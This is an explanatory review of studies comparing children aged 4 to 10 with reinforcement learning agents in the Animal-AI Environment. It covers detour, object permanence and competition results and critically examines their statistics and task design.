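# Comparing children and AI agents in the Animal-AI Environment

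## What is the Animal-AI Environment, and why test children in it?

The Animal-AI Environment is a three-dimensional computer game for experiments on intelligence. A player moves around a small fenced arena, collecting rewards and avoiding hazards before time runs out. The player can be a person at a keyboard or a computer program, which AI researchers call an agent. A team from Imperial College London, the University of Cambridge and the Technical University of Valencia released the game in 2019, along with a set of tasks taken mostly from comparative cognition, the field that studies how different animal species perceive, remember and solve problems. The team thought the usual tests of AI revealed too little. Programs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft, but each win showed only that the program could play that game. Animal researchers had spent a century devising tests meant to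 isolate one ability at a time, such as keeping track of food after it drops out of sight.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) was the first published study to compare people and programs directly in the arena. The people were children aged 6 to 10. Later studies tested younger children on hidden objects and gave language models some of the older children's tasks. In all of these studies, when a child passes a task that a program fails, the cause may be something the child understands or something about the game, and it is difficult to tell which.

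### One episode in the arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a square arena of 40 by 40 units, in which the player is a ball one unit across. A human player sees the arena on a screen from the ball's position. A program receives that view as a grid of coloured pixels, plus its own speed in three directions. At each time step the player can push forward, backward or neither, and can turn six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible moves. The ball can climb ramps and move boxes and blocks by running into them, but it cannot jump or grab anything.

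Every episode starts at zero points. The player loses 1/*T* of a point at each step, where *T* is the time limit in steps, so a player who does nothing finishes on −1. Touching a green sphere earns points equal to its diameter, which is between 1 and 5, and ends the episode. Yellow spheres earn points in the same way, but the episode continues as long as there is food left to collect. Touching a red sphere subtracts its diameter and ends the episode. Stepping on red floor subtracts one point and also ends the episode. On orange floor the episode continues, but the player loses points at about ten times the normal rate.

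Suppose the limit is 500 steps and a green sphere of diameter 2 lies beyond a strip of orange floor, which lowers the score of a player who walks on it. A player who goes around the strip and reaches the sphere after 300 steps scores 2 − 300/500 = 1.4. A player who cuts across and arrives after 150 steps, 20 of them on the strip, scores about 1.3. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* that the falling score stands in for hunger, since laboratories often withhold food before an experiment so that the animal wants to reach it quickly.

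Each task also has a pass mark, the score above which the player counts as having solved it. A raw score would not be enough, as one task on patience shows. A green sphere comes down a ramp, followed by two yellow ones. If each is worth one point, a player who grabs the green sphere at once ends the episode with a little under 1, while a player who waits, collects both yellow spheres and takes the green one last gets between 2 and 3. With a pass mark of 2, only the second player passes. The method is still crude, because a slow, careful player and a fast, aimless one can both end up below the mark, and we can't distinguish them by score alone.

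### The ten levels

The Animal-AI Testbed is the set of tasks that goes with the arena. It has 300 tasks, divided into ten levels of 30. Each task has three slightly different variants, making 900 variants in all.

| Level | Example task |
|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach a green sphere in an open arena |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better arm of a Y-shaped maze |
| 3. Static obstacles | Go around a transparent wall to the reward behind it |
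| 4. Avoidance | Cross a narrow bridge between areas of red floor |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Collect the food from every arm of a radial maze |
| 6. Generalisation | Reach a reward in an arena with unfamiliar colours |
| 7. Internal modelling | Steer around red floor while the picture goes black at intervals |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find a reward that has rolled behind a wall |
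| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Choose between three rewards and six |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a hook-shaped block to drag a reward off red floor |

The first level has no counterpart in animal research because any animal that has survived to be studied can feed itself, which can't be assumed of a program. Levels 6 and 7 also come more from worries about AI than from animal research. The levels are meant to run from easy to hard, but Voudouris and colleagues concede that the divisions are "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric".

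### From a wire fence to a transparent wall

The detour task is a good example of an animal experiment carried over into the game. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put food behind a wire fence to see how dogs, chickens and chimpanzees would respond. To get around the fence, an animal first had to move away from the food, and Köhler thought that an animal that managed this had worked out the route in its mind. Dogs usually succeeded, but *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* reports that when the food lay directly behind the fence, a dog kept pushing against the wire.

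*The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. Studies commonly find that a clearer view of the goal makes the detour harder: many animals, and human infants, go around an opaque barrier without trouble but bump into a transparent one of nearly the same shape. The usual interpretation is that they know the way round but cannot stop themselves from heading straight for the food. In one popular version, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, and then the experimenter swaps in a transparent one. *The comparative science of "self-control"* reports that MacLean and colleagues ran this test as part of a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species, and counted every direct reach that hit the cylinder as an error.

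*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how both versions work in the arena. The reward, a green sphere, sits behind a barrier or inside a transparent tunnel whose openings face sideways. When the barrier is transparent, the player sees the sphere straight ahead, but holding down the forward key only presses the player against the barrier while the score falls. To pass, the player has to turn aside and take the longer path.

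To check whether anyone could pass by simply heading for food, the researchers also wrote a small program that compares the colours on the left and right of its view and steers towards food and away from hazards. It passed 72.5% of the Y-mazes and none of the detours, so an agent that passes a detour task must be doing more than approaching what it can see.

The arena tasks are better understood as adaptations of the animal tests than as copies, which matters when comparing game scores with laboratory results. In a laboratory, the experimenter can end a trial once the animal has chosen a side. The arena has no experimenter, so the designers make the choice final with blue platforms that the player can roll off but not climb back onto. The player steers a ball instead of reaching with a paw, and has no sense of smell or touch. *CheeseBench* (2026), which tests language models on published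 rodent experiments, credits the Testbed as a pioneer but notes that it does not follow rodent protocols directly.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

Developers normally test a program on new problems of the same kind as those it trained on. The trouble is that a program can do very well on such a test through some shortcut that happens to work for that kind of problem. An out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ in kind from the training problems, though they still have to bear some relation to them. (It would be silly to fail a face-recognition system for not telling cats from dogs.)

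In a small demonstration, Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on randomly varied mazes of two by two cells until it solved 99% of them. Its success rate fell to 78% on three-by-three mazes, 55% on scrambled mazes and 41% on circular ones. A second agent, which had trained among randomly placed walls and never seen a maze, solved only 64% of the two-by-two mazes but 39% of the circular ones, nearly as many as the first agent. So most of the first agent's advantage was specific to the kind of maze it had practised on.

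The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, applied the same idea to the whole Testbed. Entrants had the arena and all the objects that could appear in it, and they could build any training tasks they liked, but they had only limited information about the test tasks. When they submitted an agent to a private server, they learned only how many tests it had passed. Sixty teams worked on the problem for four months.

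Most of them used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, repeatedly built training arenas, trained an agent, watched how it behaved and adjusted the training. One adjustment was a small bonus for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps.

Crosby and colleagues report that the entries that beat their simple food-seeking program passed an average of 76% of the Y-mazes, but only 17.5% of the detour tasks, 8% of the object permanence tasks and 3.4% of the tool-use tasks. None of these entries passed as many as 10% of the tool-use tasks.

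On tasks about support and gravity, the average entry did worse than the simple program (31% against 41%). The organisers looked at the agents' behaviour and found that many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mainly with food on the ground. Out-of-distribution tests can catch failures like this. But the level names can mislead, since an agent that does not recognise raised food will fail a gravity task however well it can predict how objects fall.

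In 2025, Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, a newer learning algorithm that had done very well in Minecraft, on one variant of every task in the Testbed. This was a much easier test than the one the competition's entrants faced, because the tasks were no longer secret. Dreamer-v3 would still have placed only 25th, two places above a hand-written program that steers by simple rules. More training or a better sequence of training tasks could have raised its score, so this result is weak evidence about the method's limits.

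### Why the organisers needed children

During the competition, Beyret and colleagues wrote that human performance on the tests was "close to 100%", but they reported no human data. The assumption was reasonable because animals and young children pass many of the original physical tests. However, the game also requires players to learn the controls, react in time, and recognise that a green ball is food and a patch of orange floor is not. If people also struggled with the tasks, a program's low score would mean much less.

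The organisers risked making a mistake that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013) defines this as a combination of two errors: treating human ability as the standard for having a mental capacity at all, and exaggerating what humans can typically do. The term comes from debates about animal minds, where one example is bending a piece of wire into a hook. Children do not reliably come up with this on their own until they are 8 to 10 years old, though it looks like something any child could do. In some experiments, adults avoid a trap on the top of a tube, where it cannot catch anything, even though they know that things do not fall upwards. Buckner’s later paper *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* argues that similar biases run through common criticisms of neural networks.

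The game was harder than the laboratory in at least one case. Human infants can pull in an object with a string at around 42 weeks, but the children in the 2022 study, who were at least six years old, did poorly on average on two arena tasks modelled on string-pulling. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the controls made the tasks difficult. The ball cannot pull, so the player must either turn away from the reward and push the handle of a large hook, or reverse into it. The hook is also too big to see all at once. The poor results are therefore not a good reason to think that six-year-olds understand less about pulling than infants do.

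Psychologists would say those children had a competence that their performance did not reveal. Competence is what someone knows or can do, and performance is what they do when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. This may be entirely due to poor control of their hands, because infants who watch a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

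The distinction does not excuse every failure. Researchers once wondered whether chimpanzees could learn language but lacked the vocal tract for speech, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because he didn't need to speak, his failure strengthened the case for a real difference in ability between chimpanzees and humans. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to assess awareness in artificial systems, recommends that testers adapt tasks to each kind of system and use several of them, since one badly adapted task can hide a real ability.

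Voudouris and colleagues give five reasons for testing humans in the arena. The first is to check that people can do the tasks. The second is to record how a living player solves each task, including the path it takes, which might help engineers build better agents. Third, human testing would help prepare for animals to play the same game by joystick or touchscreen. Fourth, it could help psychologists explain children's mistakes. If a program makes the same mistakes as a six-year-old, researchers can look for the cause by retraining the program in thousands of different ways, which they cannot do with the child. Finally, an online game lets psychologists run experiments remotely, with larger samples.

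Four of these are hopes for later research, but the meaning of every score in the competition depends on the first. Children suited that purpose better than adults in one respect, because their ages offer a rough scale. An agent might outperform six-year-olds but not seven-year-olds, and the researchers hoped to connect such a result to what changes in children's thinking between those ages. They tested no children under six, because they worried that younger children would struggle with the keyboard.

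## How did children and the competition agents compare in the 2022 study?

The children did much better than the agents, earning on average 61% of the available points to the agents' 34%. They were reliably ahead on every level except the two easiest. Some of that lead, though probably not most of it, comes from how the researchers chose the players and set the time limit.

### Who played, and for how long

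Voudouris and colleagues randomly chose four tasks from each of the Testbed's ten levels, 40 in total, leaving out any that a web browser could not easily display. They used one variant of each task. Parents signed up through social media and received £5, and the children played at home on a keyboard. Each child watched a two-minute video about the rules and could repeat the tutorial rounds as often as they liked. The children then played the levels in order from 1 to 10.

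No researcher watched the children play, so a parent or older sibling could have helped, or a child could have played twice under different names. A bad connection could also have spoiled a good run. Voudouris and colleagues therefore call their conclusions tentative. They repeated the main comparisons without the unusually high and low scorers and got the same results. A few extreme scores therefore don't explain the findings, but this check would not reveal whether many of the children had help.

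The team had at least partial data from 107 children, of whom 59 finished all 40 tasks. The competition had received 61 agents, of which 54 had complete results on the same tasks. Among the children and agents with complete results, the researchers removed any that passed fewer than two of the four tasks on level 1. They reasoned that such a child might have had a technical problem, and that such an agent lacked the basic ability to reach food. This removed 7 children and 24 agents, leaving 52 children, with a median age of 8, and 30 agents.

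The children who gave up partway may well have been struggling, in which case the remaining 52 were better players than the average recruit. The filter favoured the agents more, since it removed nearly half of them. It also selected both groups on their level 1 results, so similar scores on that level are weak evidence of equal ability, though Voudouris and colleagues do not draw this inference.

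The children also had twice as long as the agents for each task. Voudouris and colleagues allowed the extra time after a pilot in which five adults, still learning the controls, could not solve several tasks within the agents' limits. Under the arena's usual scoring, a longer limit also reduces the points lost per step. A player who takes 250 steps to reach a one-point sphere scores 0.5 if the limit is 500 steps and 0.75 if it is 1,000. If the online game kept that rule, a child could follow the same path as an agent and score higher. That advantage can't easily explain the whole result, because the children also had it on levels 1 and 2, where they were not far ahead.

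### Accuracy, level by level

Some tasks contain much more food than others, so the researchers converted each score into an accuracy, the share of the task's maximum points that the player earned. A player who scores 1.4 on a task with a single two-point sphere has an accuracy of 0.7. Nobody can reach 1, because that would mean collecting all the food in the first time step. Like the raw score, accuracy can't show whether a player was slow or made a mistake, and the study did not analyse the players' paths.

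The children's mean accuracy was 0.605, compared with 0.341 for the agents. The children's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.148 against 0.081. The researchers first wanted to know whether people could do the tasks, and at least six children solved each of the 40. But the average child scored below the average pass mark, and far below the "close to 100%" that the organisers had assumed for humans.

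The researchers compared the groups on each level using Vargha and Delaney's A, the proportion of agent-child pairs in which the agent has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The 30 agents and 52 children form 30 × 52 = 1,560 pairs. On level 3, the agents' count is 52 (by coincidence also the number of children), so A = 52 / 1,560 = 0.033. This is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen agent beats a randomly chosen child. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither group tends to score higher.

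| Level | Pairs won by the agent | A | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | 560 | 0.359 | No |
| 2. Preferences | 670 | 0.429 | No |
| 3. Static obstacles | 52 | 0.033 | Yes |
| 4. Avoidance | 267 | 0.171 | Yes |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | 201 | 0.129 | Yes |
| 6. Generalisation | 153 | 0.098 | Yes |
| 7. Internal modelling | 303 | 0.194 | Yes |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | 73 | 0.047 | Yes |
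| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | 219 | 0.140 | Yes |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 395 | 0.253 | Yes |

(The paper prints 0.349 for level 1, but 560 / 1,560 is 0.359.)

Voudouris and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that the agents "perform at the human level" in basic navigation and food retrieval. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant result means only that the data could not rule out equality, and on level 1 they came close to ruling it out. The count of 560 implies a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that two equally good groups would differ by at least this much about 3% of the time. That would normally be significant in a single test, but the researchers ran ten tests and lowered the threshold to 0.005 to avoid false alarms. Nearly half the agents had also been removed already for failing level 1, so the children were probably better at it, relative to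 the agents, than the table suggests.

The smaller gap on level 10 has a different cause. Both groups did badly on tool use, and when most players score close to the bottom, the two groups' scores can't differ much.

Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), who present a version of the arena for a player with legs in *Articulated Animal AI*, write that even the best AI models in the competition did significantly worse than a child on everything except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. In the 2022 results, however, the exceptions are food retrieval and preferences, and the agents as a group were well behind children on internal modelling and numerosity. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz may have been thinking of the top two agents, which beat the typical child on internal modelling but scored below almost nine in ten children on numerosity.

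### Where the agents failed

On levels 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, none of the 30 agents averaged above the pass mark, while some children did on each level. The gap was widest on level 3, which includes a task with food directly behind a transparent block. The two best agents drove into the block and kept pushing forward, much like Köhler's dogs at the wire fence.

Level 6 was meant to test whether agents could cope when only the superficial features of a task changed. The researchers compared a simple navigation task from level 1 with a version in an oddly coloured arena, and the agents' scores were very different (t = 24.2, where about 2 is normally enough for significance). They also tested two Y-shaped mazes built from fences instead of solid blocks. In the first, the food was inside the Y and the agent faced the Y's point from outside. In the second, the agent and the food swapped places. Only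 scores on the second maze differed significantly from scores on a similar maze in level 3.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned the kind of shortcuts that out-of-distribution tests are meant to expose. For example, an agent might learn to approach a patch of green against a familiar background, and do well only until the background changes. By this argument, a player that understood detours would do just as well if the walls were a different colour or it started on the other side of the fence.

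The argument is plausible, and the transparent block supports it, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The two maze comparisons gave p-values of 0.031 and 0.054, which are close to each other despite falling on either side of the usual threshold. The paper reports no direct test of one fence maze against the other. The swap may also affect how hard the maze is, since a ball pushing against the outside of a point may slide off to one side and get round by accident, while a ball inside the Y gets stuck in the corner. The average child seems to have found the second maze harder too, passing the first but scoring only around the pass mark on the second.

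The colour comparison has a different problem, because the paper is inconsistent about which task it used. The results section gives the number of a recoloured navigation task, but the discussion gives the number of a task that the paper elsewhere describes as an escape maze with recoloured walls. If the researchers compared the escape maze with open navigation, the drop could be due to the maze as much as the colours.

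When the 2022 study came out, the researchers also did not know which training arenas most entrants had used. An agent that had only ever seen grey walls might fail in a pink arena because of a gap in its training that its developer could have fixed quickly. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the results may not hold for deep reinforcement learning in general. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that AIs "lack several cognitive abilities" that the children possess. Four tasks per level are limited evidence for that conclusion.

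The children had a different kind of experience from the agents. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a task in which the food sits on a pillar, too high to reach, and the player has to push a tall box into the pillar to knock it down. (Shanahan also co-wrote the children's study.) None of the agents solved it, but 42% of the children did, including six of the ten ten-year-olds. Neither the video nor the tutorial showed anything on a pillar. The children had spent years wanting things that were out of reach and using one object to move another, and Shanahan and Mitchell think they applied this experience to the game. The agents' only experience was of an environment with a few types of object.

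This explains what the agents lacked better than a list of missing abilities does, but a score of zero on this task may also have a simpler cause. Some of the agents that overlooked raised food in the competition may never have detected anything on the pillar to knock down.

### Two agents with the same total

The two best agents on the 40 tasks were "ironbar", which had come second in the competition, and "Trrrrr", which had won it. Their mean accuracies were almost identical, at 0.490 and 0.488, but their scores on individual levels were quite different. Each agent scored higher overall than about 22% of the children.

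| Level | ironbar's percentile among the children | Trrrrr's percentile among the children |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | 97th | 46th |
| 2. Preferences | 38th | 72nd |
| 3. Static obstacles | 12th | 4th |
| 4. Avoidance | 79th | 75th |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | 33rd | 48th |
| 6. Generalisation | 1st | 18th |
| 7. Internal modelling | 62nd | 74th |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | 25th | 0th |
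| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | 11th | 11th |
| 10. Causal reasoning | 32nd | 21st |

Each level has four tasks, so one success or failure can move an agent far up or down this table. On level 1, ironbar did far better than Trrrrr at collecting ten yellow spheres scattered among ten red ones. On level 3, ironbar passed both ramp tasks and Trrrrr failed both, even though Trrrrr's developer had rewarded it for moving upwards. In a later task, the food had dropped into a hole, but Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of searching for it.

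The two agents got opposite results on two similar tasks testing patience. On the one with a green sphere and two yellow ones coming down a ramp, ironbar succeeded, while Trrrrr and the average child did poorly. On the Level 7 task, in which the picture goes black at intervals, Trrrrr succeeded and ironbar failed. Voudouris and colleagues think that probably neither agent could delay gratification and that each happened to suit the layout of one task. If only the first task had been used, ironbar's success might have been taken as evidence that it could delay gratification.

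Both agents did better than the average child on several tasks, including simple food retrieval and a zigzag route between two patches of red floor. They also beat the average child on two of the four tasks with blackouts, which involved steering around a small red area and collecting three yellow spheres. The agents received their speed in each direction as numbers at every step, even when the screen was black, while the children had to read it off a display as the clock ran down. So although the level is called "internal modelling", these results don't necessarily show that the agents kept a better picture of the arena in mind. Quick reactions may also explain some of the agents' success on the simpler tasks.

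The children's and agents' scores overlapped a little. An algorithm that sorted all 82 players into two groups using only their scores put the agent ironbar with 42 of the children, and the other 29 agents with the remaining ten. A second method grouped ironbar and four children with the other agents. So children can produce a profile of scores that looks like an agent's, at least when they play at home with nobody checking that the game works.

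### Age and gaming experience

Every age group scored significantly higher than the agents, but in the main analysis no age group differed significantly from any other, so age did not provide the scale that the researchers had hoped for. In an alternative analysis, the nine-year-olds did better than the six- and eight-year-olds. The study included only seven six-year-olds and between nine and sixteen children at each of the other ages, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect of age.

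The published averages by age can't be used because their table appears to contain a copying error. The rows for six- and eight-year-olds have the same mean, median and standard deviation to four decimal places, and the rows for seven- and ten-year-olds differ only in the last digit of the median.

Gaming experience was a better guide to the children's scores, which fell into two loose clusters. Children who often played games with a joystick were more likely to be in one of them (φ = 0.53, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Oddly, the paper's discussion credits experience with keyboard games, although that link was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The analysis was exploratory and can't show that gaming caused the difference, but it suggests that the arena partly measures skill at video games and that some children's scores understate what they know about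 barriers and hidden food.

Unfamiliarity with the controls wasn't what stopped the best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, at the transparent block. *Animal-AI 3* (Voudouris, Cheke and colleagues, 2023) reports that Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for 20 million, while the children had a short video and a few practice rounds.

### Dreamer-v3 on the full Testbed

The competition agents date from 2019. In a 2025 paper, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tested a newer algorithm, Dreamer-v3, after training it for 25 million steps on Testbed tasks, adding the levels one at a time. It beat a program that moved at random on only four levels (food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling), even though a third of the 900 arenas in the final test had appeared in its training.

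The 2023 preprint of the same paper compares the players by their odds of passing, meaning the number of passes for each failure. Dreamer-v3's odds were 6.5 times those of the random program, close to the 6.2 times for a hand-written program that steers towards food. The ratio was about 22 for both Trrrrr and ironbar, and 47 for the children. The ratios between pass rates are smaller. For example, if the random program passed one task for every 20 it failed, its pass rate would be about 5%, compared with about 25% for Dreamer-v3, 52% for the two competition agents and 70% for the children.

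The researchers also gave the same training to Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. It would have placed 61st out of 64 in the competition, one place below the random program. Yet Trrrrr and ironbar were customised versions of PPO, which their developers had trained on arenas of their own design. How a developer adapts and trains an algorithm can evidently determine whether it comes first or performs at chance level. This is another reason not to treat Dreamer-v3's result as the best that Dreamer-v3 can do.

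The comparison with children is looser than in the 2022 study because the researchers tested no new children. They reused the scores of the original 59, including the seven excluded from the first analysis for failing level 1. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) uses the same scores to judge language models. The children had played only 40 tasks, so they have no scores on the other 860 tasks on which Dreamer-v3 was tested.

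## Do trained agents know that hidden objects still exist?

There is not yet good evidence that any agent trained in the arena knows that hidden objects still exist. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents and compared them with children aged 4 to 7. The children found hidden rewards about two-thirds of the time, while no trained agent found them much more than a quarter of the time on any kind of task. For most of the agents, though, it is unclear whether they failed because the reward was hidden.

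The 2022 study had the same problem, but worse. The agents did far worse than the children on hidden objects, but Voudouris and colleagues used only four such tasks and no matching versions in which the reward stayed in view. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward that rolls to the left and disappears behind a wall. An agent might fail this task even if it has object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when they cannot be seen, because it gets lost and runs out of time. It might also pass without object permanence, because going forward and then turning left had often led to rewards in training.

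### Three tasks and the shortcuts they block

To separate these explanations, Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues introduced a battery of tasks called O-PIAAGETS in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (2022). The name is an acronym honouring Jean Piaget, who studied object permanence in infants. The battery has over 13,000 tasks with hidden rewards and over 250,000 simpler ones. The 2024 study used three kinds of task from it.

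The three-cup task comes from a set of tests for primates, in which an experimenter hides a reward under one of three cups and the animal may lift only one. In the arena, the player watches a green sphere drop behind one of three walls and then chooses a ramp. The player cannot go back after taking a ramp, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

In the grid task, the player looks down from a large ramp as the sphere falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and then has to drop into the right one.

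The third task is based on an experiment with newborn chicks. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object, which became its companion. The chicks got used to rejoining the object after it moved behind one of two identical screens. When the researchers then used two screens that differed in height, width or slant, the chicks consistently chose the one that could be hiding the object. In the arena task, the game holds the player still while a reward rolls from the centre towards one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions, the picture goes black while the reward is still equally far from both sides. When the picture returns, the player has to infer the reward's location from the direction it was rolling, or from the fact that only one wall is big enough to hide it.

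A player could pass the cup and grid tasks by going to the last place where the reward was visible, without any idea that it still exists. This shortcut fails in the blackout, because the player last saw the reward near the middle. Another shortcut, going behind the largest wall, would work on many of the chick tasks, but not with three cups of equal width or a grid with no walls. A program that combined the two shortcuts might do well on all the tasks, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether a player knows that hidden objects still exist.

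Each task also has a control version with the same layout and movements, in which the player can see the reward throughout. The cup walls are transparent or missing, the holes are shallow, or the reward stops in the open. If an agent passes the controls but fails the hidden-object versions, it can evidently handle the ramps and obstacles, and it probably failed because the reward was hidden. If it fails both, the results don't show whether it has object permanence.

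### The children and the agents

The 30 children came to a laboratory in Cambridge in early 2023, so this time researchers watched them play. The children used a small hand-held controller to help "Farmer John" find apples and avoid lava. They played a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks as many times as they liked, and then 38 hidden-object tasks, with a break and stickers after every ten. Three children did not finish, but the researchers kept their partial results.

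The researchers compared the trained agents with two kinds of untrained program. Five agents that moved randomly in different ways gave a minimum score. A heuristic agent followed hand-written rules to approach a visible reward, turn away from red floor, and go around walls. It had no memory, so its score was an estimate of how well a player could do through good movement alone. Voudouris and colleagues decided in advance to count an agent's results as robust evidence of object permanence only if it beat both kinds of program.

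The researchers trained five agents with each of two algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, giving each of the five a different set of tasks. PPO adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, making actions that led to reward more likely. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how the arena will change and how much reward will follow, and uses those predictions to improve the agent's choices.

| Agent | Training tasks | Training steps | Basic tasks passed (PPO) | Basic tasks passed (Dreamer-v3) |
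|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic tasks | 2 million | 75.20% | 80.49% |
| 2 | Basic tasks and 300 controls | 4 million | 34.55% | 9.35% |
| 3 | Basic tasks and all controls | 8 million | 37.40% | 18.29% |
| 4 | Basic tasks, 300 controls and 300 hidden-object tasks | 6 million | 10.57% | 10.98% |
| 5 | Basic tasks, all controls and 300 hidden-object tasks | 10 million | 5.28% | 9.76% |

Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did best of the agents on hidden objects. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each player passed.

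| Player | Cups: control | Cups: hidden | Grid: control | Grid: hidden | Chick task: control | Chick task: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47.22 | 60.78 | 70.83 | 69.18 | 70.83 | 68.18 |
| Heuristic agent | 41.76 | 11.46 | 58.00 | 3.85 | 68.38 | 48.57 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1.16 | 0.00 | 70.42 | 5.73 | 40.58 | 21.43 |
| Dreamer 4 | 6.48 | 7.01 | 20.83 | 5.73 | 26.62 | 25.40 |
| Random agents | 12.50 | 6.65 | 8.72 | 3.27 | 7.15 | 3.08 |

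### The clearest case: Dreamer 3 on the grid

Dreamer 3 passed 169 of the 240 grid controls (70.42%), almost the same as the children's 70.83%. It could therefore get down from the ramp and into the right hole when the reward was in view. With deep holes, it passed only 11 of 192 tasks (5.73%), while the children still passed 69.18%.

The heuristic agent's score fell similarly, from 58.00% to 3.85%, because it steers by what it can see and remembers nothing. Dreamer 3 behaved as if it had the same limitation. A player who reached the holes and picked one at random would succeed between a twelfth and a quarter of the time, depending on the number of holes, and Dreamer 3 did worse than that. Perhaps it often didn't try a hole once it could see no reward, but the paper does not report the agents' paths.

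Dreamer 3 had trained on every control task but none of the hidden-object ones, so its failures may reflect the unfamiliar deep holes as well as the hidden reward. The children's tutorial had no hidden rewards either, but they had years of experience with things disappearing into boxes and cupboards. Dreamer 4 had trained on some hidden-object tasks and got the same 5.73%, but it passed only 20.83% of the controls, so it may have failed many of the hidden-object versions for other reasons.

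The researchers found that both agents' 5.73% was only just significantly better than the random agents' 3.27%. They did not correct for the dozens of comparisons they made, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Where the controls give no answer

On the cup task, all ten trained agents passed fewer controls than the random agents did. Dreamer 3 passed 1.16% of the controls and none of the hidden-object versions. Its failure on the hidden-object versions is not evidence about object permanence, because it could rarely get even a visible reward.

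Six of the ten agents did worse than the random agents even on the basic tasks, which all ten had trained on. The random agents passed 34.44% of these tasks. The agents with the least training did best. The step counts work out to 2 million per batch of tasks, which suggests that the agents trained on the batches one after another and forgot the earlier ones. Such forgetting is common when neural networks train on tasks in sequence. The training was also short, with the longest run only a seventh as long as that of Trrrrr, the competition winner. Voudouris and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the settings and training sets they used.

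The chick task has a different weakness: the heuristic agent, which has no memory, passed 48.57% of the hidden-object versions. The reward can only be on one of two sides, and an agent whose rules take it around walls will sometimes find the reward behind one. Three of the Dreamer agents did significantly better than the random agents, but that is a weak test, and all three scored well below the heuristic agent. Dreamer 4 scored almost the same on the two versions (26.62% and 25.40%), which would look like object permanence if the scores were higher. Dreamer 4 had also practised on some of the same tasks.

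The children did worse on the cup control, where the reward was in plain view, than on the hidden-object version (47.22% against 60.78%), although the difference was not significant. Hiding the reward is unlikely to have helped them. They played only one cup control, during the tutorial, when they were still learning to use the controller. Their 47.22% matches 17 passes in 36 attempts, which is more attempts than there were children, so the researchers apparently counted repeated tries. The children had had more practice by the time they reached the hidden-object tasks, so their control scores are a poor measure of how well they could move around by then.

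The children failed about a third of the hidden-object tasks, but this doesn't mean that they lacked object permanence. Infants as young as five months expect hidden objects to continue to exist. A four-year-old who chose the wrong hole had more likely forgotten which hole was right, lost control of the ball or got bored.

Children's pass rate over all tasks rose with age, from 67.91% at age 4 to 72.70% at 5, 74.57% at 6 and 85.96% at 7. The paper calls this a clear upward trend, but there were only six four-year-olds, fifteen five-year-olds, six six-year-olds and three seven-year-olds. One unusually good seven-year-old could account for much of the rise from age 6 to 7.

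Animal researchers have misinterpreted failures before. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe early studies in which an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of the dog's sight, and left the reward somewhere new. The dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. A control would have revealed this problem only if it had included the same distraction.

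### Estimating an agent's abilities from its mistakes

Comparing two pass rates uses only a little of the information in thousands of results. Burden and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates several abilities at once. It starts from what each task demands, such as how far away the reward is, whether there is a ramp, how many hiding places there are and how long the reward is out of sight. For each ability, a formula converts the difference between the agent's level and the task's demand into a number between 0 and 1. For memory this is

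σ(*m* − *t*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

*m* is the agent's memory in seconds and *t* is how long the reward is hidden. An agent with *m* = 2 gets 0.73 if the reward is hidden for one second and 0.12 if it is hidden for four.

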